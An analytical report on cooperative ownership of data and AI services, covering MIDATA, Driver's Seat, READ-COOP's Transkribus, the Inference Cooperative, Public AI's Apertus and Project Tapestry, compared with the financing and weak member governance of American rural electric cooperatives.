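Some platform cooperatives have avoided this kind of split. Stocksy United, a Canadian cooperative that licenses photographs and video, started selling in 2013 and was still operating in 2024, when it answered Tortorici's survey of platform cooperatives. It has separate membership classes for founders and advisers, staff, and contributing artists. Its founders had built a successful picture agency, iStockphoto, so the cooperative had members with technical and commercial skills from the beginning. Its website is also easier to run than a service that has to find someone a car within minutes.

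Stocksy limits how many artists it admits, which gives each a better chance of making sales. An AI cooperative could use a similar cap to keep its membership manageable and vet applicants. But artists Stocksy turns away have no vote, and a capped AI cooperative would also exclude most of the people its model affected.

Toomer-McAlpine (2026) reports in *Subvert co-operative* that Subvert, a member-owned music marketplace, launched this year with more than 20,000 members, including artists, labels and supporters. Its co-founder Austin Robey says the idea came from what happened to Bandcamp, a music site popular with independent artists. Bandcamp's owners sold it to the games company Epic in 2022 without consulting its users, and a year later Epic sold it to Songtradr, which kept only about half of Bandcamp's staff. Member ownership can prevent this because members with voting control can refuse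 a sale. Subvert is too new to show whether so many members can also supervise the people who build and maintain the site.

Getting members to take part is a common difficulty. Mannan and Pek interviewed 21 founders and senior leaders of platform worker cooperatives and found some successes in member participation but many challenges. But Tortorici's survey, which identified 27 active platform cooperatives among the 86 organisations that replied, found that managers at 15 of them ranked limited access to finance as their biggest problem. Six of the 27 had revenue above $1 million in 2023, while 14 took in less than $50,000.

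Tortorici also lists more than 60 organisations that had failed or become inactive. This list and the 27 active ones are not enough to conclude that about 70% of platform cooperatives fail. About 245 organisations received the survey and most did not reply, so there may be many more survivors. The list of failures gives no founding or closing dates, and it includes some enterprises that were probably never platforms, such as a brewery. The survey replies can also be unreliable, as two members of one cooperative answered separately and gave different numbers for its workers and members.

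To calculate a survival rate, researchers would need to find every platform cooperative founded in a given period, including those that closed before anyone noticed them, and check which were still trading after a fixed time. If 40 had started in 2018 and 18 were still trading in 2023, the five-year survival rate would be 45%. Researchers would also need the same figure for investor-funded start-ups of similar size in the same industries and countries. Many of those fail too, and without the comparison nobody can say how many of the 60 closures cooperative ownership contributed to.

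## Data cooperatives and why they have stayed small

Few data cooperatives exist, and one of the better-known American ones has stopped being a cooperative, even though pooling data looks like a cheap way for ordinary people to gain some control over AI models. AI developers need data, and people who join a data cooperative already have it, in the form of medical records, trip logs or browsing histories. Drivers in New York, by contrast, had to pay engineers to build their main asset before they could own it.

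*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) describes the cooperative as a steward that enforces the rules its members have agreed for using their pooled data, while each member keeps the rights to their own data. In a data trust, appointed trustees make decisions on the contributors' behalf. A data union mainly bargains with outside buyers, though a data cooperative also has to bargain if it wants to influence AI developers.

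### How MIDATA works

MIDATA is a nonprofit cooperative in Zurich that stores personal data, especially health data. Participants open an account and deposit their records. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, the cooperative encrypts every dataset, logs each access and lets only the account holder see the data in an account.

Under MIDATA's bylaws of June 2019, a data ethics council of three to seven people, elected by the members, reviews any research project that would use these records. The council makes a recommendation to the board, which decides. An approved project still needs the explicit consent of each account holder, even if the researcher wants only anonymised data. Account holders can share some records and not others, and they can export or delete their data.

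Any payment for the data goes to the cooperative. MIDATA pays no dividends and doesn't let people sell access to their records, because it considers such incentives ethically problematic. It puts any surplus into the platform and its nonprofit purposes.

Only members of the cooperative can vote, and they don't have to open a data account. Account holders don't have to become members, so someone could contribute years of medical records without having a vote. People who live in Switzerland can apply to join by buying a single share for 40 francs, which gives them one vote however much data they have contributed. Members elect and remove the board, and can change the bylaws with two-thirds of the votes cast.

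MIDATA gives individuals an immediate veto over their own data, but its members are much slower to act as a group. Suppose it has 10,000 account holders and 2,000 members, and a university wants to train a model that predicts asthma attacks. If the board approves the project over the ethics council's objection, the council or 200 members can demand a special general assembly, which the board must convene within eight weeks. In the meantime, any account holder can refuse to take part. If 3,000 agree, the university can train its model on their records even if the other 7,000 object.

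MIDATA also does well on part of the accountability test, since members can dismiss the board and an injured patient would know whom to sue. But only the cooperative's own assets cover its liabilities, which might exceed those assets after a large leak.

The MIDATA cooperative was still active in June 2026, according to *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, Online Info.ch's extract of company data. In March it celebrated a prize for a medical app called SERO. Its home page gives no membership or revenue figures, so it is unclear whether the cooperative has grown.

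### What became of Driver's Seat

Driver's Seat, founded in 2019, tried to earn money from its members' data. Its app recorded the hours and earnings of ride-hailing and delivery workers and helped them work out when driving paid best. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that drivers used the app for free and the cooperative sold aggregate data to municipalities. The DRK Foundation, which supported the cooperative, expected governments to use the data for planning and for making and enforcing policy.

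The Rockefeller Foundation, another supporter, reports that the app tracked more than five million trips. The cooperative evidently found it harder to sell data than to collect it. InovaCoop's *Driver's Seat*, a Brazilian case study, lists selling the data to pay members among the cooperative's challenges. In March 2024, the cooperative's entry in the Platform Co-op Directory described it as being in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and listed funding and competition for market share as its difficulties.

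The app outlasted the cooperative. According to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*, it now belongs to the Observatory, a research group at Princeton University, and former cooperative users have to open new accounts. Drivers still get free tools for tracking their earnings, and their data can contribute to research, but they now use the app as research participants and no longer own it.

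Researchers connected with the observatory have also found a way to use pooled trip data without selling it. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collects drivers' pay and passengers' fares to calculate the share that a ride-hailing company keeps. If a passenger pays $40 and the driver receives $24, the company's share is 40%. Data from thousands of trips can show lawmakers a pattern that a single trip can't. The researchers designed the tool with labour organisers during a campaign for pay transparency in Colorado. *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, links this work to SB24-075, a Colorado law that requires companies to show drivers what each passenger paid.

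Trip data may therefore be worth more to drivers as evidence than as something to sell. But drivers didn't need to own FairFare to benefit from it, so its usefulness supports pooling data but only weakly supports cooperative ownership.

### Why there are so few

The Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to have more control over their data, and the Decentralization Research Center interviewed 16 experts between November 2024 and January 2025 to explore whether data cooperatives could be a viable alternative to the business models that dominate the digital economy. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts knew of plenty of theory but few working examples. It also reports that Driver's Seat had been financially unsustainable as a cooperative.

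Many of the experts doubted that personal data has much value in itself, because its price depends on what a buyer can do with it. Salus.coop, a Catalan cooperative that pooled health data, ran into this problem. Drug companies already had the kinds of data that could make them money. Salus.coop could offer data they lacked, including information on air quality and members' social and economic circumstances, but the companies wouldn't pay for it because they saw no way to profit from it.

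Low prices make recruitment harder, since a cooperative can't promise members much income. The experts also pointed to unclear law and a lack of shared technical systems for handling many separate data agreements. Sixteen interviews can't establish which obstacle matters most. Still, several of the experts had founded or advised cooperatives, so they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. In their final report in July 2025, Nicole and colleagues still said that organisations founded as data cooperatives were largely at the developmental stage.

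Investor-owned rivals have recruited far more people than data cooperatives have. Platform.coop's *Data Intermediaries* puts the membership of Gener8 at 600,000 and that of Swash, which also collects browsing data, at 320,000. These figures are probably from about 2023, since the undated article describes ChatGPT's rise as recent. It attributes the rivals' growth to venture capital, which lets them spend heavily on finding users. Investors expect to get their money back through a sale or a stock market listing, and a cooperative that intends to stay member-owned can't offer either.

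User Cooperative, an American start-up developing a web browser, shows that a founder may give up early member control to reach that scale. It plans to divide profits among members by their share of clicks, so a member with one millionth of all clicks would get $15 from a profit of $15 million. Each member is also meant to get one vote, but only after the cooperative has 1.5 million members and has taken in $15 million in revenue. The founder says the delay protects against an early takeover. The delay also means that members have no control over the people in charge during the years when the most important decisions are made, and perhaps permanently if the browser never reaches those targets.

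### Why size alone brings little bargaining power

Primavera de Filippi, a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, said in an interview that selling one person's data was not a good business. She thought collective data was more promising, but only if people bargained together and buyers could verify what they were getting.

An invented example shows why one person has so little power. Suppose a developer has records from 100 million similar people, and its model earns an extra $10 million a year each time the number of records grows tenfold. If some of those people withhold their data, the developer loses the following amounts:

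| People who withhold data | Developer's yearly loss | Loss per person withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| 600,000 | About $26,000 | 4 cents |
| 50 million | About $3 million | 6 cents |
| 90 million | $10 million | 11 cents |

A cooperative as large as Gener8 could therefore demand at most about $26,000 a year, which might not cover the legal fees for negotiating the deal. The developer's loss per person rises only when the cooperative controls so much of the data supply that its share is hard to replace.

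A small cooperative can do much better if its data is rare. Suppose 25,000 people have a certain disease, a developer needs records from 10,000 of them, and the finished model would be worth $20 million. If 20,000 patients join a cooperative, the developer can find only 5,000 elsewhere and can't build the model without a deal. The cooperative could ask for up to $20 million, or $1,000 a member. But if 5,000 members make their own deals with the developer, it has all the records it needs. The developer also doesn't need the cooperative if hospitals hold copies of the records and are free to sell them.

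Account holders in a cooperative like MIDATA can export their records and take them elsewhere. This protects them from the cooperative, but it also means that the cooperative can't promise to withhold their data. A cooperative that bound its members to act together would have more bargaining power, but a member who disagreed with the majority would have less control over their own medical history.

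In his review of the literature on collectively governed AI, Garrido-Merchán finds that data cooperatives give contributors a say and a share of the benefits, but are poor at monitoring members and penalising misconduct once they grow large. MIDATA's bylaws fit this description, because the only penalty they provide is exclusion. An excluded member may lose little more than a vote, since an account doesn't require membership. A cooperative that wanted to sell data would also have to pay someone to check that members' records were accurate, or buyers would have no reason to trust them.

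Data cooperatives may be easier to build and run when their members are institutions rather than individuals. A few hundred institutions can monitor one another more easily than millions of individuals can, and each brings thousands of records. Credit unions formed the Credit Union Data Exchange in 2023 to pool anonymised customer data, and they share the income from selling access to approved outsiders. But credit union executives fill the exchange's board, so savers have at most an indirect say through their own credit union.

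### What control over data gives over a model

A data cooperative has the most power before training begins, when it can refuse a project or attach conditions to its consent. The asthma patients, for example, could require the university to keep the model away from insurers, share any income with them and let them test it. The university might agree if their data was hard to replace.

After training, the university has the weights, and the patients have to rely on a contract. Account holders can delete their records from MIDATA's platform, but this doesn't change a model already trained on them. If the university broke its promise about insurers, the cooperative could sue, but it couldn't switch the model off. The cooperative would keep some power if the model needed regular updates, because it could refuse to supply new records. A model that predicts taxi fares would soon be out of date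 without updates, but one that recognises a disease that changes little might go years without them.

Federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place, gives contributors somewhat more protection. Each hospital or clinic keeps its records on site, trains the model on its own computers, and sends only the resulting updates to a coordinator, which combines them. But Garrido-Merchán observes that the participants' influence depends on whether they help set the training objective and the rule for combining updates, or merely join a project that a coordinator has designed. Someone also has to decide who controls the finished weights.

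Garrido-Merchán concludes that a data cooperative is likely to last only if it also has a way to get computing power, because otherwise it can't act on the data it holds. A cooperative may be able to afford this for a small model, and Transkribus, the handwriting-recognition cooperative, trains its own. A frontier model needs far more computing power, so a data cooperative would almost certainly have to supply its data to a corporate lab. Unless a government required labs to pay or consult the people whose data they use, the cooperative's influence would depend on how much the lab would lose by training without that data.

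## Cooperatives that already run AI services

READ-COOP, a cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria, trains AI models itself, whereas a data cooperative usually has to hand its data to someone else for training. READ-COOP's members own the models as well as the business, and its service, Transkribus, turns images of old handwriting into searchable text. The Inference Cooperative gives its members access to models that other organisations built, and owns none itself. The Public AI Inference Utility similarly provides access to publicly developed models, though it may not be a cooperative.

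### How READ-COOP came to own its models

The European Commission funded the early work on Transkribus, software that reads handwriting, by putting €10.6 million into two research projects between 2013 and 2019. By the end, the software misread fewer than one character in 20, and more than 20,000 people had registered to use it. The universities behind it then needed a way to keep it running, so in July 2019, 12 institutions and individuals founded the cooperative READ-COOP.

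Much of what outsiders know about READ-COOP comes from *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025). Eight of its nine authors are members of the cooperative, and one of the paper's two peer reviewers did not approve it. The paper's figures deserve more trust than its praise because they are specific and sometimes unflattering.

By one count, READ-COOP had 227 members in 30 countries in October 2024. Individuals made up 45%, and universities, libraries and archives most of the rest. READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* now puts the membership above 250.

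A share costs €250. An individual needs one share to join and gets one vote, however many more they buy. An institution needs four shares for its first vote and can have at most five votes, which require 20 shares, or €5,000. Individuals hold 14% of the votes if every institution has five votes and 45% if every institution has only one. Giving institutions extra votes departs from the equal voting in the 1995 cooperative principles, but no member can have much more than 2% of the votes, so nobody can buy control.

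READ-COOP says its general meeting of members has the final say. Members vote on the statutes, policies and finances, while a board of two to five directors, at least two of whom must be employees, runs the business and appoints the executives. New York's Drivers Cooperative had a walkout despite having staff seats, but READ-COOP replaced both its chair and its managing director in May 2025 without a comparable split.

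Attendance at the annual meeting fell from 62% of members in 2020 to 29% in 2025, although the number of people attending rose from 34 to 75 as membership grew. Terras and colleagues still consider this turnout exceptional, citing research in which 95% or more of cooperative members took no part in governance. Transkribus had about 235,000 user accounts in October 2024, but only about one voting member for every thousand accounts. Corrected transcriptions from both members and non-members help train the models.

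### Who pays for Transkribus

Members' fees pay for very little of READ-COOP's work. At the standard rates of €62.50 a year for individuals and €250 for institutions, 227 members would bring in about €38,000, which might cover half the cost of an engineer. The cooperative earns its money by selling credits and subscriptions for processing pages, and by taking on large contracts from archives. Everyone gets 100 free credits a month.

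Staff are READ-COOP's main cost. It had the equivalent of about 21 full-time employees in October 2024, after a small cut that reduced staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover. That left 30% for computing, storage and everything else, whereas computing is the largest expense for frontier labs. Even so, READ-COOP has 1.2 petabytes of storage capacity, including backups, and had to replace the storage and high-performance computers that the University of Innsbruck provided at first.

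The members' capital could not have paid for the original research. Individuals hold about a tenth of the shares. If each holds only one, all the members together have put in roughly €250,000, about a fortieth of what the European Commission spent. READ-COOP's engineers also built its newest recognition engine by adapting TrOCR, a text-reading model that other researchers had published, and training it further on about 180,000 pages of handwriting.

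The members did supply training data that would have been hard to buy. Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive, for example, contributed to the 18 million words used to train a model for Dutch handwriting. These archives also use the model, so they have a direct interest in its quality. A drivers' cooperative that pays for software engineers does not have this overlap between suppliers and users.

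READ-COOP keeps the weights private, and users can't export the models they train on its platform. Terras and colleagues argue that a large AI company could otherwise copy the models and put the cooperative out of business. One of the 34 members who answered a survey in 2023 complained, "Transkribus is expensive to use, and you don't own the model data". The complaint is partly right, because members own a share of the cooperative but can't take a copy of the model when they leave. But under this arrangement READ-COOP both legally owns the models and holds them itself. If members vote to withdraw a faulty model, the cooperative's employees can do so without asking a supplier.

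It is unclear how many other cooperatives could do the same. Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that built and hosted its own AI for others to use. Terras told a writer at the technology cooperative Hypha that start-up funding was probably a major reason (Andi, 2026, *The Other AI*). Handwriting recognition was also a narrow problem, with an existing community of librarians, archivists and volunteers willing to work on it for years. A general-purpose model has no such community and costs far more to train.

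### The Inference Cooperative and its two charters

Schneider had no research grant when he started the Inference Cooperative. In late September 2026 he registered a web address, connected some free software with the help of an AI agent, and had a basic chat service running within a day or two.

Schneider's first charter gave him all the power, but required this to change once the cooperative had 50 members. It reached that number in about a month, and members then agreed to a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss Schneider as general manager. Members of User Cooperative, the browser start-up, must wait far longer to get a vote. Schneider's threshold was low enough for members to take control while most of the important decisions were still open.

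Legally, however, the Inference Cooperative is a project of Metagov, a nonprofit research network that Schneider helps lead. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, the nonprofit normally holds the project's money and signs its contracts, so the members govern the cooperative without owning it in the ordinary sense. If they dismissed Schneider as manager and he resisted, the result could depend on whether Metagov honoured the charter. There is no sign that it wouldn't, but the members' right to dismiss him would be more secure if he didn't help lead the organisation that has to enforce it. Schneider sees an advantage in the arrangement because American nonprofit law restricts what anyone can do with the money and the mission.

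Members of the Inference Cooperative pay what they can afford, from $5 a month, and all receive $15 of credit. If the credit reflects what the cooperative pays its suppliers, a member who pays $5 and uses all of it costs the others $10. Two members who pay $20 each would cover that. Many members pay $15, which roughly breaks even, but the cooperative expects these payment levels to change as use grows and leaves the decision to its members.

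Other decisions are about the service itself. On 25 November 2026, members approved the remit of a computing infrastructure group, according to the Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*. Any member can join the group, which may propose new suppliers or look after machines the cooperative owns. However, the whole membership must approve any change of infrastructure. A smaller dispute was over whether the chat service should search the web by default. jbwexler (2026) opened the discussion on 18 November in *Decide whether web search should be on by default*, and it was still open after 11 comments. Searching by default is convenient for newcomers, but some people worried about security.

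The cooperative also runs four AI agents, each with its own job and limits on what it can access. The Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* explains that only a person has root, the unrestricted access that lets someone change or shut down a whole computer system. Whoever has root can act quickly in an emergency, but could also cause a lot of damage in a dispute.

New York's drivers lost their app in roughly that way. The Inference Cooperative has less to lose, because its models are public and its tools are open source. If the people running its servers left, technically skilled members could rebuild a basic service elsewhere, perhaps in days. The cooperative would lose some data and a lot of goodwill, but not an asset that took years to build.

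### Why inference is easier to share than training

Schneider chose inference because its cost rises with use. If 100 members each use $15 of computing in a month, the cooperative owes its suppliers $1,500. At 10,000 members, it owes $150,000 but also collects dues from 10,000 people. If half of them leave, the bill falls by half. The cooperative can therefore start small, and a mistake in the first month costs little.

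A cooperative would have to raise the money to train a model before its members could use it. A $10 million model, which is cheap by frontier standards, would cost 10,000 members $1,000 each, and the training bill would be no smaller if half of them later left. Open membership would make the problem worse, because people could wait for others to take the risk and then join on ordinary terms. The cooperative could charge latecomers more, but it would still need someone to pay upfront for each model.

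Members of a cooperative that develops models would also vote on different things from members of one that only runs them. While training a model, developers make many of the decisions that matter for safety, such as what data to include, what dangerous knowledge to leave out and which requests the model should refuse. A cooperative that only runs a model can choose when to use it, add instructions or filters, decide what to record and set a price. It can also train an open model further, as READ-COOP did with TrOCR. This costs much less than training one from scratch, but the model keeps most of what the original developer put into it, including undiscovered faults.

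### Public AI and the Swiss model it serves

The Public AI Inference Utility opened in September 2025 to give people access to models that public institutions developed. Its best-known model is Apertus, which came out the same day. Schneider, who advised the founders, calls the service a consumer cooperative, but Public AI calls itself a nonprofit. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *A laboratory for digital governance* lists it among the projects of Metagov, the nonprofit that also sponsors the Inference Cooperative.

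Public AI is most likely a nonprofit project operating under Metagov's legal entity, and Schneider was probably describing its purpose more than its legal form. The descriptions could all be true, since an organisation can be both a nonprofit and a cooperative, as MIDATA is. But a consumer cooperative has to give its users votes, and on its home page Public AI asks people to contribute code, models or computing without mentioning membership. Until it publishes a rule letting users elect or remove the people in charge, it is weak evidence about cooperatives.

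Users had no formal part in making Apertus either. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, through the Swiss AI Initiative. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what went into Apertus and in principle repeat the training, which they can't do when a developer releases only the weights. Repeating it would take a supercomputer, though, and publication lets outsiders inspect decisions afterwards but doesn't give them a vote.

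Apertus 1.5, the latest version, launched on Public AI in July 2026. It can interpret images, work with four times as much text at once and use other software better. It is still well short of the frontier, though the available comparisons don't measure the gap. The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as competitive with the best open models of the same size, and it would probably have compared Apertus with larger models too if it believed Apertus had matched the frontier. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion, although it uses only some of them at a time, and size is a poor measure of ability.

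Public AI also depends on others for computing. Its partners include Amazon's cloud business, Intel and public computing centres in Germany and Australia. Having several suppliers protects it if one leaves, but it still relies on the Swiss institutions to train Apertus. If they stopped developing the model, Public AI could keep serving the last version but would get no newer ones from them.

### What happened when three countries trained together

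Project Tapestry is an attempt to share model training among organisations. In September 2026, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reported that organisations in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models at four sites without moving their training data. They used federated learning, periodically merging the sites' weights and continuing training from the merged model.

The project page doesn't state the size of these models, but its roadmap gives a sense of their scale. A small model trained from scratch is not due until the end of 2026, and an attempt at a frontier model would come in summer 2027 or later, if the partners can find enough computing, data and money. September's result therefore shows that institutions without a common employer can coordinate a training run, but not that they can produce a competitive model.

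The AI Alliance was unusually open about what went wrong. Merging the sites' weights half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. Frequent merging needs fast and reliable connections, which poorer partners may not have. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. However, a site could continue training when another dropped out.

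The unequal exchange between India and Australia matters for governance. Even if a consortium gave each partner one vote, the better-equipped one might learn little from the other because the other's hardware is slower. The partners would have to agree whether to slow down the faster site, share computing, or accept that some members shape the model more than others, which is a political decision as well as a technical one.

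Another failure occurred when the researchers trained a model further on culturally specific material to adapt it to a particular society. Its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A cooperative's members might likewise vote for a model that respects patients' privacy, see it answer a questionnaire correctly, and not notice that it handles patients' records just as it did before. They would need to test the model's behaviour as well as vote on its values.

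Tapestry's partners would each own any version they adapted for themselves. Control of the shared base model is less settled. The plan calls for contributions from everywhere, central technical integration, and governance that all partners trust, but work on the legal entity is still under way. Whoever runs the integration will have a lot of influence over how contributions enter the model. Every partner will also receive the base model, which makes the weights harder to protect.

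### Which decisions reach the members

| Service | Who trains the model | What members decide | What remains with others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transkribus | READ-COOP's staff and users, building on published research | The cooperative's statutes, policies and finances | The design of the published model it adapted |
| Inference Cooperative | Outside developers | Which models to offer, suppliers, prices, and whether to keep the manager | Training data, built-in safeguards and future versions |
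| Public AI | Public institutions, including the makers of Apertus | No member vote established | Training, and much of the computing |
| Project Tapestry | Partner institutions together | Each partner's own data and adapted versions; votes on the base model not yet settled | Technical integration, which happens at the centre |

Only READ-COOP's members clearly govern an organisation that trains its own models, and those models do one narrow job. If someone found a serious fault in one, READ-COOP could withdraw it, change the training data and release a corrected version. The Inference Cooperative could remove a faulty model from its service within hours, if the person with root access acted, and switch its members to another. It could not correct copies that others had downloaded, and it would probably have to wait for the developer to fix the original.

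The Inference Cooperative also has little influence over developers. A company that sells access to a model loses revenue when a large customer leaves, but a developer that gives its model's weights away loses nothing directly. If the cooperative grew to a million members and they all stopped using a Chinese open-weight model, the companies that host it would notice. Its developer might care about the publicity, but it would have no duty to consult the members about the next version.

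## How rural electric cooperatives were financed, and whether a frontier model could be

A cooperative that wanted a say in how developers train a model would probably have to pay for the training. That cost looks as far out of reach as electric lines once did to American farmers, when private utilities wouldn't build the lines and no group of farmers could afford to build them alone. Within about 20 years nearly all farms had power, most of them from farmer-owned cooperatives. But almost all of the money came from the federal government, and members have had only weak control over many of these cooperatives ever since.

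### Federal loans for farm power lines

In 1935 only 10.9% of American farms had electricity from a power station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's history of its own work. Companies that were willing to extend a line usually charged the farmer $2,000 to $3,000 a mile to build it, and then charged more for electricity than people in town paid. Morris Cooke, an engineer, had calculated in 1933 that rural lines could cost far less. In May 1935 President Roosevelt created the agency and chose Cooke to run it, with $100 million to lend, or $1.88 billion in 2020 dollars according to the Richmond Fed.

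Cooke's first choice was private utilities, which he expected to borrow 95% of the money because they already had the equipment and staff (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, *Democracy and Dysfunction*, 2018). The utilities asked for more than $113 million to connect 351,000 customers. That was more than the agency had, and about five million farms had no power at the time. The companies also wouldn't guarantee the rates that farmers would pay. Cooke turned them down. Legal obstacles kept many town-owned utilities from expanding into the countryside, so he was left with cooperatives, which had received about 90% of the agency's loans by the end of the decade.

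A new cooperative typically collected $5 from each household and had a good chance of a loan if it could sign up three households per mile of line. At that density, fees raised about $15 a mile, while the average mile cost $941 to build in 1936. Members therefore supplied less than 2% of the construction money, and the agency was willing to lend the full cost. Cooperatives had 25 years to repay at roughly the government's own long-term borrowing rate of 2.5% to 3%, while a private lender would have charged at least 6%. In 1944 Congress fixed the rate at 2% and extended the term to 35 years.

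The agency also designed cheaper lines, drafted bylaws, trained managers and audited accounts. By 1939 its borrowers were building lines for less than $825 a mile. The share of farms with electricity rose to 33% by the end of the 1930s, 78% by mid-1949 and 96% in 1956. Private companies built some of these lines, occasionally just to take the best part of a new cooperative's territory. By 1959, though, cooperatives served 70% of farms.

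The Rural Electrification Administration later argued that farmers had needed access to capital rather than subsidised interest, since the 2% it charged was about what the government itself paid to borrow in 1944. This is only partly convincing, because a lender that charges no more than its own cost of borrowing earns nothing for the risk of default, which in this case fell on taxpayers. By 1985, two cooperatives had defaulted on federally assisted loans totalling billions of dollars (Keck, *Reevaluating the Rural Electrification Administration*, 1985).

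Once the lines were earning money, members also contributed through the surpluses their cooperatives kept. An electric cooperative that ends the year with a surplus usually keeps the cash and records each member's share as a "capital credit", which it pays out, sometimes decades later, when the board thinks it can afford to. REC, a cooperative in Virginia, expected to return about $8.1 million this year, starting with members whose credits date from the late 1980s. Those members had in effect lent the cooperative money interest-free for almost 40 years.

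By the late 1960s federal loans no longer met the cooperatives' needs, which averaged about $480 million a year between 1965 and 1970, while Congress provided about $330 million. In 1969 the cooperatives invested their own money to set up a lender, the National Rural Utilities Cooperative Finance Corporation. It borrowed more on the capital markets against that money and had lent $133 million by mid-1972. That year 43 cooperatives supplied by a Missouri power producer needed $240.6 million. The federal agency provided 30%, the new lender 10%, and other investors, mainly insurance companies, 60%. Private investors were willing to lend by then because the cooperatives had decades of steady income from customers who couldn't easily leave.

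Electric cooperatives now serve about 42 million people, according to the *Electric Cooperative Fact Sheet* from NRECA, their national trade association. There are 830 local distributors and 60 larger cooperatives that generate or buy power for them. The distributors own these 60, so a member's influence over a power station passes through two boards.

### Members who own the lines but rarely vote

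More than 70% of electric cooperatives had turnout below 10% in board elections, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), which used government data for 2006 to 2011. Turnout was lower in larger cooperatives and often below 5% in those near big cities, while small, remote ones often reached 20% to 30%. There appears to be no newer national count, since Smith (2026), in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*, still relies on this one. More recent local evidence is similar, with board races at four northern Michigan cooperatives often drawing less than 10%, according to Groundwork Center's *Voting Has Begun for Boards of Rural Electric Co-ops*.

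Members' lack of interest is an old problem. Attendance at most annual meetings in the early years was 20% to 30%, and a poll of members in Texas in the late 1940s found that two-thirds didn't know they owned the cooperative. Jeter and colleagues connect this partly to the way the cooperatives raised money. Members had invested almost nothing, and a manager in Wisconsin reported that people were starting to think of the projects as government property. If so, the loans that made the cooperatives possible also gave members less reason to supervise them. A bigger investment might not help much, though. Someone with $1,000 in a cooperative of ten million people has more to lose than a farmer who paid $5, but with one vote in ten million, they still have little reason to spend hours reading about candidates.

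Some boards have made their directors harder to replace. In 2009 Randy Wilson, a folk musician, became the first person in 71 years to challenge a sitting director of Jackson Energy Cooperative in Kentucky. He lost by 740 votes to 151. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies, which let one member vote on behalf of another, and handed them to people at the meeting. At Citizens Electric in Missouri, a board-appointed committee votes on behalf of any member who once signed a proxy and doesn't return a ballot. Its official turnout was regularly above 90%. Smith describes a Georgia cooperative that covers seven counties but holds its election in one church, midweek, for an hour and a half.

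The best-known case is the Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, which Lyndon Johnson dominated while he was a congressman. Decades later, some of its directors had served for as long as 40 years, with the help of proxy votes controlled by a committee the board appointed. A member who wanted to ask about solar panels couldn't find out the directors' names. The manager had been stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and people went to prison. Members started the investigation, but their votes alone weren't enough to remove the board. Pressure from newspapers, lawsuits and state legislators forced it out, and the cooperative then abolished proxy voting and opened its meetings and records.

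Pedernales and Jackson both show that reform is possible. Jackson banned proxies soon after Wilson's defeat, and a newcomer beat an incumbent there in 2013. The Kauai Island Utility Cooperative in Hawaii lets members vote by phone, internet or mail and pays an outside agency to count the ballots. Its average turnout was 31%, among the highest in the country, but it is also small and its electricity is expensive, so easier voting may explain only part of the high turnout.

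Nobody knows how common the worst practices are. Smith chose examples from earlier research and from conversations with organisers, and didn't survey every cooperative's bylaws. Jim Cooper, a Tennessee congressman who criticised electric cooperatives in 2008, said 13 years later in Inside Climate News' *A Legacy of the New Deal, Electric Cooperatives Struggle to Democratize* that consumers were no better protected. He was not a neutral judge of his own warning, but few outsiders check on these boards. Most states leave the cooperatives to regulate themselves, and the federal lender gave up many of its controls over them in 1995.

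Low turnout could also mean that members are content. Southern Changes' *A Question of Power* quotes the manager of a Mississippi cooperative calling it "a vote of confidence in the board", though he was answering complaints that his board excluded Black members. Better evidence is a 2025 J.D. Power customer survey in which cooperatives took eight of the top ten places among electric utilities. People can judge a power company by its bills and blackouts without attending a meeting, but they couldn't judge an AI developer this way, because a model might answer their questions well and still have a dangerous ability that only specialist tests would reveal. An AI cooperative would therefore need active members, or at least independent experts who report to them, more than an electric cooperative does. Low turnout would leave it open to capture.

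Many electric cooperatives in practice give one vote to each meter rather than each person, so a family of six gets one vote. Members of a Texas cooperative complain that businesses with many meters get many votes. An AI cooperative that gave each account a vote would have the same problem with companies that open thousands of accounts.

Jeter and colleagues suggest letting outsiders buy badly run cooperatives, to give managers a reason to perform well. This might make electricity cheaper, but in an AI cooperative it would let a wealthy company buy the model from inattentive members, which member ownership is supposed to prevent.

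### Why cooperatives find it hard to raise capital

Economists usually give four reasons why cooperatives struggle to raise money from their members. One is that people can benefit without investing, by waiting to join until others have taken the risk. Another is that members may leave before an investment pays off, so older or less committed members tend to vote for lower prices now over spending on the future.

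A third problem is that members can't spread their risk the way an investor with small stakes in 50 companies can, because their money is tied to a business they already depend on. If a farmers' dairy fails, they lose their savings and their buyer together. Finally, members usually can't sell their stake for what it is worth. If someone puts $1,000 into an AI company and its value triples, the shares sell for $3,000. In most cooperatives the same person would get back $1,000, possibly years after asking for it, plus modest interest, though they would also have had the use of the model.

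Rural electrification avoided most of these problems. Households couldn't use a line without joining and paying for their power, and farms didn't move. Members had only $5 at risk and little reason to sell so small a stake. The government supplied patient capital and took the losses if a cooperative failed.

According to Jeter and colleagues' summary, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argues that owners choose the form of business that costs them least overall, including the cost of governing it together, which is separate from raising money. Governing together is easy when members want the same thing. Farmers who sell oranges all want a high price for them, and rural households nearly all wanted cheap, reliable power. Hansmann thinks city dwellers formed few electric cooperatives partly because their interests differed more. Members with different interests take longer to reach decisions,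 and the losing side may stop cooperating or leave.

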